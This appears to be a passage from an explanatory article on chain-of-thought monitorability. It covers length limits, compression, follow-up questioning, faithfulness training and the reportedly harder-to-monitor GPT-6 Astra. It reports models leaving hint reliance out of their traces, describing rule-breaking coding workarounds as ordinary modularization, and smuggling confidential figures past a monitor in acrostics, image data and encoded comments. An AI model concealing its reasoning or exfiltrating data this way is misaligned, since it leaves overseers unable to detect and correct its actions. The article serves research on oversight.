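Length can also be limited during training, and in one study a higher limit seems to have lowered monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems with three maximum response lengths, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. The table shows the monitorability scores after training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

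| Limit during training | Mathematics | Code | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The model with the highest limit was slightly better at solving problems but harder to monitor. Code accounts for more than half of the drop in the average score, and the score on general questions hardly changed.

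This doesn't conflict with OpenAI's result, because the limit applied during training. A low limit teaches the model to reason concisely, much like ThinkPrune. The researchers suggest that a higher limit lets the model learn diffuse, repetitive reasoning, which is harder to monitor. Another possibility is that their monitor, a 32-billion-parameter model without reasoning training, missed more of the mentions in longer text. In that case, the traces might be just as complete but harder to search.

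The result agrees with the 2026 hint experiment in which length-penalized models stated their reliance on hints more often. Both suggest that moderate pressure towards brevity in training can help a monitor. However, both experiments used small models trained on mathematics, and the comparison of limits used only one of these models.

The same researchers found that the difficulty of the training problems had a larger effect. The average score was 0.21 after training on problems the model solved in at most half of its attempts, and 0.39 after training on problems it solved in at least half. They think the model rarely received a reward on the hard problems and so never developed consistent ways of reasoning. Across their experiments, model versions with more predictable responses also tended to be easier to monitor. A developer who raises the length limit to train on harder problems may therefore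 be making two changes that lower the score.

### What an average over a training run can hide

OpenAI tracked monitorability during two of its own large reinforcement learning runs. The average score rose early in training and then changed little, so OpenAI concludes that reinforcement learning at its current scale does not materially harm monitorability. It also notes that these are only two runs and that much larger ones could have different results.

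The average score could stay level if traces became shorter and less informative on a few tasks but more informative on others. Comparing the change in trace length with the change in score on each task would help show whether the two are related.

In the smaller runs in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, the change in monitorability varied with the task and the training data. Training Qwen3-4B on science questions reduced its monitorability slightly on science and considerably on code and in a test of sandbagging. Training on a mixture of all the data raised the two models' average score by 0.15 in the first 300 steps and by another 0.09 by step 800. With mathematics alone, the average rose by 0.11 early on and then fell by 0.04.

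These figures probably exaggerate the early gains, because the researchers took the best score from the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. They then measured later changes from that peak, which makes those changes look worse. Some of the drop in the sandbagging score may also be the kind of false alarm that Guan and colleagues found in their own sandbagging test.

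### Tasks that don't need a written trace

Difficulty can make long traces incomplete, but very short traces can be incomplete because the model doesn't need to write anything to get the answer. A model that can do the whole pens problem in its layers may write only 7.20 at low effort. At higher effort it may add the steps, but only if it has learned to do so.

OpenAI studied this indirectly by training a family of models whose compute for pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) differed by a factor of up to about 100. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. OpenAI ran each model at several effort settings and compared models at points where they solved the same share of problems. In general, a small model at high effort could come close to the performance of a large model at low effort and was easier to monitor.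 One would expect this if the large model did in its layers some of the reasoning that the small model had to write down.

OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. OpenAI also measured ability on the same kinds of problem the models had trained on. The experiment shows that the larger models' traces revealed less to a monitor at the same level of ability. It doesn't show which steps the models performed without writing them down, because OpenAI did not look at activations.

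An influence such as a hint may not need the trace either. Zaman and Srivastava measured how far hints act through traces that never mention them. For each question they took one trace written without the hint and one written with it, and combined them with the prompt in different ways. If p is the average probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(prompt with hint, trace written without it) − p(prompt without hint, trace written without it)

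indirect effect = p(prompt without hint, trace written with it) − p(prompt without hint, trace written without it).

Suppose p is 10% with neither the hint nor the new trace. If adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the old trace raises p to 40%, the direct effect is 30 points. If swapping in the new trace without adding the hint raises p to 25%, the indirect effect is 15 points.

The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was metadata that gave the answer away, and the indirect effect when it was a pattern of black squares. For the professor's opinion, this varied between models and tasks. A model that can read the answer straight from the metadata has little use for its trace, so more writing wouldn't be expected to reveal the hint. But the small models hardly ever mentioned the black squares either, however many traces they wrote, even though the squares did act through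 the text. More reasoning gives a model more opportunities to mention an influence but doesn't make the model treat it as worth mentioning.

These results suggest that traces are most complete on problems of medium difficulty. If a problem is easy enough, the model can solve it without writing out the steps. If the model can solve it only by writing out steps, the trace has to include them. If the problem is too hard, the model falls back on guesses and hints that it may not acknowledge. This is a conjecture, but it would also explain why Qwen3-4B stated its reliance on hints most often in traces of medium length. If it is right, models should solve more problems without writing as they improve, and their traces should become less informative on tasks that once required written steps.

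### GPT-6 Astra writes less and reveals less

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI reported a change of this kind in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its trace. The overview does not give trace length as a cause, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the overall gap to shorter traces, including more that are empty or nearly so. These shorter traces often leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs.

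The overview also describes its findings as largely based on tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. That is true of the evasion results, but the gap attributed to shorter traces appeared in the ordinary tests, where nobody asked Astra to hide anything.

For these tests, OpenAI used the suite from December 2025 with a few additions and GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Both models generally scored higher when they wrote more, as in the earlier results. When both ran at medium effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower in almost every environment.

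OpenAI then compared the two models at similar trace lengths. Astra writes less at a given setting, so this usually means comparing Astra at higher effort with Sol at lower effort. The gap narrowed as traces grew longer, but the details differ between tests:

| Test | Astra compared with Sol at similar trace lengths |
|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena (a hidden harmful task) | Small gap in short traces, largely closed in longer ones |
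| Health questions with missing evidence | No worse in short traces once empty ones are excluded, gap largely closed in longer ones |
| Impossible coding tasks | Worse in short traces, gap closed in longer ones |
| Health questions with a patient's opinion | Still worse in longer traces |
| Destructive actions | Still worse in longer traces |

In the first two tests, the problem seems to be mostly how little Astra writes. When it writes a reasonable amount, the monitor finds about as much in its traces as in Sol's. On the coding tasks, wording also matters. Astra tended to describe rule-breaking workarounds as ordinary modularization (splitting code into parts), while Sol was more likely to state that it was getting around a restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment, and attributes much of the difference to the monitor's threshold for treating text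 as suspicious.

Longer reasoning did not make Astra's trace complete on health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in the trace looked independent of it. This resembles the pens example, where a model took 7.20 from a colleague and wrote a full trace. Extra lines of plausible reasoning can make such a trace longer without making it more complete.

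On the same health questions, however, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra. A test limited to the trace misses these disclosures, just as it would miss the calculations that Zhu and colleagues saw move from the trace to the answer. A monitor with access to everything still generally did worse with Astra, so the disclosures did not make up for the loss overall.

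The monitor's score for actions sometimes improved without the model being more open. In one SHADE-Arena task, Astra scored as more monitorable than Sol because it was worse at hiding what it had done. Both models smuggled the same confidential figures out in a document. Sol hid them in acrostics, image data and captions, whereas Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments.

### Why Astra writes so little

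One likely reason is that Astra needs to write less. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra competition mathematics problems and required it to answer with no written reasoning. OpenAI reports the result as a time horizon, which is how long people take to solve problems that the model gets right 50% of the time. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

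Even a much smaller increase would matter for monitoring, because the harmful behaviour a monitor looks for often takes less thought than a competition problem. A trace of a given length could also cover less of the work than before. The institute found Astra's traces generally understandable, but they were more compressed than Sol's and had more unclear phrases, which a token count does not distinguish from clear ones.

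OpenAI describes Astra as having both less need and less inclination to put its reasoning into words, but does not say how training produced either. Astra is also better at following instructions about what its trace should contain, and in discussing this related change, OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it did not directly grade the traces to any significant extent. A length penalty can lower a reward without anyone grading a trace's content, so one may still have played a part.

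Astra's design is another possible explanation. Fortune (2026) describes it as using looped transformers, which pass text through some of the same layers more than once before producing a token. The extra passes allow more computation per token, which could reduce how much the model needs to write. But the safety experts who spoke to Fortune worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, and less that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its traces, but does not make the same claim about their length.

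The comparison with Sol can't show what a length penalty does to a large commercial model, because Astra differs from Sol in its training, its abilities and reportedly its architecture, any of which could have shortened its traces. To isolate the effect of the penalty, OpenAI would need to train two versions of Astra identically except for the pressure on length, then test both on the same questions at the same effort settings.

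## Can a short trace be kept complete, or completed afterwards?

If a trace is too short for a monitor, the developer can ask the model for more after it has answered. OpenAI tried this in its December 2025 study. It kept the original prompt, trace and answer in the context and added a question about the property it was monitoring, such as whether the hint had played a real part in the answer or whether the model had done "something sketchy". The model then wrote a second trace and a second answer.

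OpenAI found that follow-up questions improved monitorability, especially when the model had first answered at low effort. The results were averaged over its whole suite and four reasoning models from 2025 (o3-mini, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking). Asking repeatedly and giving the monitor every follow-up trace improved monitorability further. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the follow-up answer, so the traces contained more of the relevant information than the answers did.

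The method uses extra compute only when a developer questions a response. But a short trace may not show that anything is missing, so the developer would have to question some responses at random as well as the suspicious ones. OpenAI calls the results preliminary because it tried only a few kinds of question. It also suggests asking the follow-up at a higher effort setting than the original question.

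### Does the model recover the step or make one up?

Suppose a model answered the pens question with only 7.20, and someone then asks for the price before the discount. The model says 8. It may have computed the 8 the first time and retrieved it now, since a model can draw on what its layers produced at earlier points in the text. Or it may have calculated the 8 only when asked. A user could still check the arithmetic with an 8 calculated afterwards, but it wouldn't show how the model got 7.20. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it had carried digits was probably an explanation made up when it was asked.

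OpenAI's average could include some of these late explanations. A model that guessed the answer to a physics question could pass a process test by naming the right theorem afterwards. Hint tests are harder to inflate, because a model that said it had used every hint would lower its true negative rate.

One check is to give another model the same prompt, trace, answer and follow-up question. If it identifies the hint's influence equally well, the first model's reply adds nothing that a careful reader couldn't infer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) cites a similar earlier experiment in which a model predicted its own output more accurately than another model could. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack, though predicting an output is different from reporting the steps behind it.

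Researchers could test whether a follow-up question recovers a missing step by combining it with the activation test described earlier. They would replace the model's internal 8 with a 10, so that it answers 9.00, and leave the change in place while they ask for the price before the discount. The model will output 8 if it recalculates from the question and 10 if it retrieves its earlier result. It could also reach 10 by working backwards from 9.00, so the researchers would need to give an unaltered copy the same text and question. If the copy outputs 8 and the altered model outputs 10, the follow-up has recovered the step. Nobody appears to have run this test on a compressed model.

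### The monitorability tax

A developer can also avoid the problem by replacing a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller, easier-to-monitor model at high effort, as in OpenAI's pretraining comparison. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra compute and the small loss of ability that result from this choice.

In an invented example, a large model uses 10 units of compute per token and solves 70% of problems with 1,000 tokens each, or 10,000 units per problem. A smaller model uses 2 units per token but needs 8,000 tokens per problem to solve the same share, or 16,000 units. At equal ability, the tax is therefore 6,000 units per problem. If the developer used all 16,000 units on the large model instead, that model could write 1,600 tokens per problem and might solve 73%, so at equal compute the tax is three percentage points of ability.

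OpenAI measured ability as the average share of problems solved on GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025 and Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems. It described the possible trade as slightly less ability for far more monitorability. However, it relied on a single training run per model and estimated points between the effort settings it had measured. It also left out waiting time, which could matter to users when a model has to write eight times as many tokens.

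The trade may be worse for planted cues. Hase and Potts found that GPT-OSS-120B's monitorability stayed roughly flat as they raised its effort setting. Before any special training, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was as easy to monitor as the 4-billion-parameter version. They didn't compare models at equal ability, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI, but it suggests that a smaller model won't necessarily name more of its influences. Either way, the trade would use up some of the compute a developer saved by compressing traces.

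### Rewarding models for naming influences

Hase and Potts change the training instead. They ask a model each question with and without a cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the trace and the answer, and predicts the first model's answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace to state the cue's influence correctly, with up to ten attempts. Training then makes successful rewrites more likely and the original traces less likely.

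On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, this raised the monitor's detection rate for cue-driven answers from 12% to 87%. False alarms stayed below 3%, so the model had not learned to attribute every answer to the cue.

Naming the cue took hardly any extra text. On MMLU questions, GPT-OSS-120B's traces averaged 137 words before training with rewriting and 133 afterwards. When Hase and Potts used reinforcement learning with the same reward but no rewriting, the average rose to 187 words. Training with rewriting also worked better than training without it on cues the model had not seen in training.

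They did not combine this training with a length penalty, but the pressure against one extra sentence need not be large. Take Arora and Zanette's reward in the earlier example, with α = 0.2 and a standard deviation of 163 tokens. For a response of average length, adding a 15-token sentence costs about

0.2 × 0.25 × 15/163 ≈ 0.005,

where 0.25 is the slope of σ at its midpoint. A bonus of 0.01 for correctly naming an influence would outweigh this. But a developer can pay the bonus only when it knows what influenced the answer, which in practice means cues it has planted.

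Models may not extend the habit to other influences. Hase and Potts also tried cues that argue against an option, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect. The geometric mean of the monitor's two rates rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Training on cues also didn't carry over to predicting answers to related questions without cues.

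*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes another method, which made traces more faithful and shorter, with less backtracking. But faithfulness conflicted with accuracy. When the researchers combined the rewards for faithfulness and correctness, faithfulness rose more slowly and correctness stopped improving.

*CASE* (2026) combines training with a restriction on the model while it runs. The model can't look directly at the prompt when it writes its answer, so information from the prompt has to pass through the trace. The paper reports that this improved faithfulness by an average of more than 37% over the strongest alternatives, with competitive accuracy. It did not test compression. The restriction also doesn't guarantee a complete trace, since Jia and colleagues point out that an answer can depend on a trace that still omits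 something important from the prompt. Under this restriction, a model could copy the colleague's 7.20 into its trace without naming the colleague, then read it from there.

### Choosing which steps to cut

A developer can also shorten traces with a rule that protects the necessary steps. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu and colleagues sample responses, keep the correct ones, delete every step that doesn't lead to the answer and train the model on what remains. Their joint method also trains the model to predict each step from only the earlier steps that logically support it. For each step it maximizes

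(1 − α) × log p(step | all earlier text) + α × log p(step | supporting steps only).

This discourages the model from relying on text that doesn't logically support the step. They tested it on an instruction-following version of Qwen3-4B. In the table, unsupported dependence is the share of the model's reliance on earlier text that goes to text outside the supporting steps.

| | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Joint method |
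|---|---|---|---|
| MATH: average response | 654 tokens | 641 | 616 |
| MATH: accuracy | 75.7% | 78.2% | 78.8% |
| MATH: unsupported dependence | 17.3% | 19.8% | 18.3% |
| Omni-MATH-2: average response | 1,195 tokens | 1,178 | 1,118 |
| Omni-MATH-2: accuracy | 34.3% | 35.9% | 35.9% |
| Omni-MATH-2: unsupported dependence | 22.1% | 22.1% | 20.9% |

Responses became about 6% shorter, a much smaller reduction than with most length penalties. On MATH, the joint method undid some of the harm from ordinary fine-tuning but left unsupported dependence slightly above its original level.

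The rule is also better at keeping logical steps than admissions of what influenced the answer. Suppose a trace contains the full pens arithmetic and the sentence "my colleague says 7.20, so I will go with that". The arithmetic is enough to support the answer, so the rule could delete the sentence even if the colleague's figure decided the answer.

A rule that cut every step after the model can first answer would remove more. *Drop the Act* (2026) calls all of those steps performative, and Zhai and colleagues count the same steps as redundant, although a reader would still need some of them. *Drop the Act* separates the question of when the model can first answer from whether the written steps support the answer or caused it.

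Zeng and colleagues protect other qualities of the model rather than particular reasoning steps. They filtered two collections of human and AI preferences to keep only pairs in which the better response was also shorter, and trained on these with DPO. Qwen3-8B's traces became 19.3% shorter on GSM8K and MATH-500 with no loss of accuracy, but about 5% to 7% longer on two AIME sets. The share of harmful requests it handled safely fell by 3.8 percentage points, compared with about 10 for L1.

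Part of that advantage may come from the DPO model shortening its traces less. On the harmful requests, its traces were 5% shorter than the original model's, while the L1-Exact model's were 19% shorter. But length can't be the whole explanation, because TokenSkip, a method that removes individual tokens, made the traces 27% shorter and lost only 3.5 points. Zeng and colleagues can't tell whether their choice of data or DPO itself made the difference. They tested safety, hallucination and languages, but not whether the shorter traces were complete.

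### Repairing a compressed model

Anwar and colleagues tried to restore what compression had removed from GPT-OSS-120B's traces. They sampled several responses to each prompt and checked how probable each output was after its own trace and after the others:

reward = [log p(output | prompt, own trace) − log(mean of p(output | prompt, trace) over all the traces)] / output length.

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.4 on average, the difference in log probability before dividing by length is log 2, or about 0.69. If every trace makes the output equally probable, the reward is 0. Training concentrates on the least informative traces. It also limits how far the model can change what it outputs after a given trace, which makes it harder for the model to invent a private code.

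When applied after 200 steps of compression, this repair recovered 56.3% of the lost score for coverage and legibility on GPQA-Diamond and kept 80.2% of the token savings. However, halfway through compression, the model had already achieved about 81% of the savings, based on the median lengths given earlier, and its score had fallen less. The table compares the repair with stopping compression at the halfway point.

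| Test | Loss avoided by stopping after 100 steps | Loss recovered by repair after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 44% | 56% |
| MMLU-Pro | 44% | 42% |
| AIME | 44% | 24% |

On GPQA-Diamond, compressing further and then repairing the model was somewhat better than compressing less. On the other two tests it was no better by this score, although the halfway model may have saved fewer tokens there. The repair also improved models compressed for only 100 steps, so a developer could compress less and still repair the model. Emmons and colleagues suggest developers use their coverage and legibility grades to track the effects of such decisions, which could include when to stop compressing.

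The repair doesn't directly reward naming an influence. If the colleague's note makes a model answer 7.20 on every attempt, the answer is equally probable after every trace, so a trace that mentions the colleague gets no extra reward.

A clearer trace may not have affected the answer either. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tests this by measuring how much each step changes the probability of the final answer. When the prompt contained a cue, most traces had no step that durably changed that probability by at least 0.1. Anwar and colleagues applied a similar test to their compressed model. The share of traces with at least one influential passage rose from 37.4% to 41.9% after repair, but the 95% intervals overlap widely, so the increase could be due to chance.

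### When outsiders can't see the trace

Outsiders can't check whether a trace is complete if the developer hides it or shows only a summary. For its December 2025 comparison with other companies' models, OpenAI used three that gave access to full traces: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek-R1 model and Kimi K2 Thinking. Anyone who runs a model with public weights can read everything it writes, which helps explain why so much compression research uses Qwen models.

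Summarizing a trace adds a second round of compression. If traces name a hint in 60% of cases and summaries keep half of those mentions, users will see the hint named in 30% of cases. They can't tell from the summary whether the model or the summarizer left it out. Follow-up questions also help less when the trace is hidden, because OpenAI's models revealed more in the trace than in the follow-up answer, and users see only the answer.

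*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) includes the monitorability of traces among 20 ways to govern AI systems while they run. Most of the 20 rely on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari finds them ready only where the company running the model cooperates. Developers can cooperate without publishing their traces by giving independent testers access, as in the UK AI Security Institute's assessment of Astra's traces. These testers can repeat hint and process tests on the full traces and check whether the summaries shown to users leave out what the traces disclose.
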